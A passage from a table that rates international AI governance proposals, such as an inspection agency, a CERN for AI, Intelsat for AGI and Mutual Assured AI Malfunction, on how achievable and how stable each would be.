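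| Agency with power to inspect frontier developers | Unlikely, because the United States and China would both have to admit inspectors | Uncertain: chip suppliers could press most countries to comply, but not easily the two leading powers |
| CERN for AI with a monopoly on frontier work | Very unlikely, because the leading countries would have to close or surrender their own projects | Doubtful, because members could leave with valuable knowledge |
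| Intelsat for AGI | Unlikely, but easier for the United States to accept because it would keep most of the votes | Plausible before AGI; afterwards the host might be able to ignore its partners |
| Open Global Investment | Largely in place; binding American promises would be harder to obtain | Fairly likely in ordinary politics; doubtful if seizing a company meant controlling superintelligence |
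| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Partly in place: states can sabotage one another, but may not yet expect to be attacked | Perhaps for a short time; hidden projects, unclear limits and retaliation could all end it |
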